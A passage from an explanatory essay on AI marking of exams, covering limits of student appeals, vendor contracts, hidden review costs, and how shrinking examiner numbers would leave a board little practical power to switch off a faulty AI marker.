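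Appeals can correct errors only for students who ask for a review. Libnanews describes four American politics courses in which GPT-4 marked about 88% of 3,080 short answers and any student could request a human re-mark. Few did, but as Libnanews notes, a small number of challenges doesn't prove that there were few errors.

A contract can require the vendor to report faults, hand over records and pay for re-marking. The student isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it, so it helps her only if the board does.

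Together, these costs could use up much of what AI marking saves. FE News' *Digital Assessment* notes that research has yet to establish where AI increases efficiency once human review and quality assurance are included. Williamson cites a warning that an off-the-shelf LLM may be less cost-effective than people hope, because gathering the evidence to justify its marks is slow and expensive.

An exam board can easily write a policy that lets it withdraw an AI system, but to use that power it needs enough examiners to mark without the system. Suppose 900 examiners used to finish a board's marking in three weeks, and the board now employs 300 to check an AI system. If it discovers a serious fault on the first day and switches the system off, the 300 will need nine weeks to do the marking, assuming they can still mark as fast as before. Universities may not hold places open that long. The board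 would be under heavy pressure to leave the system running, and would have little control over the results in practice.
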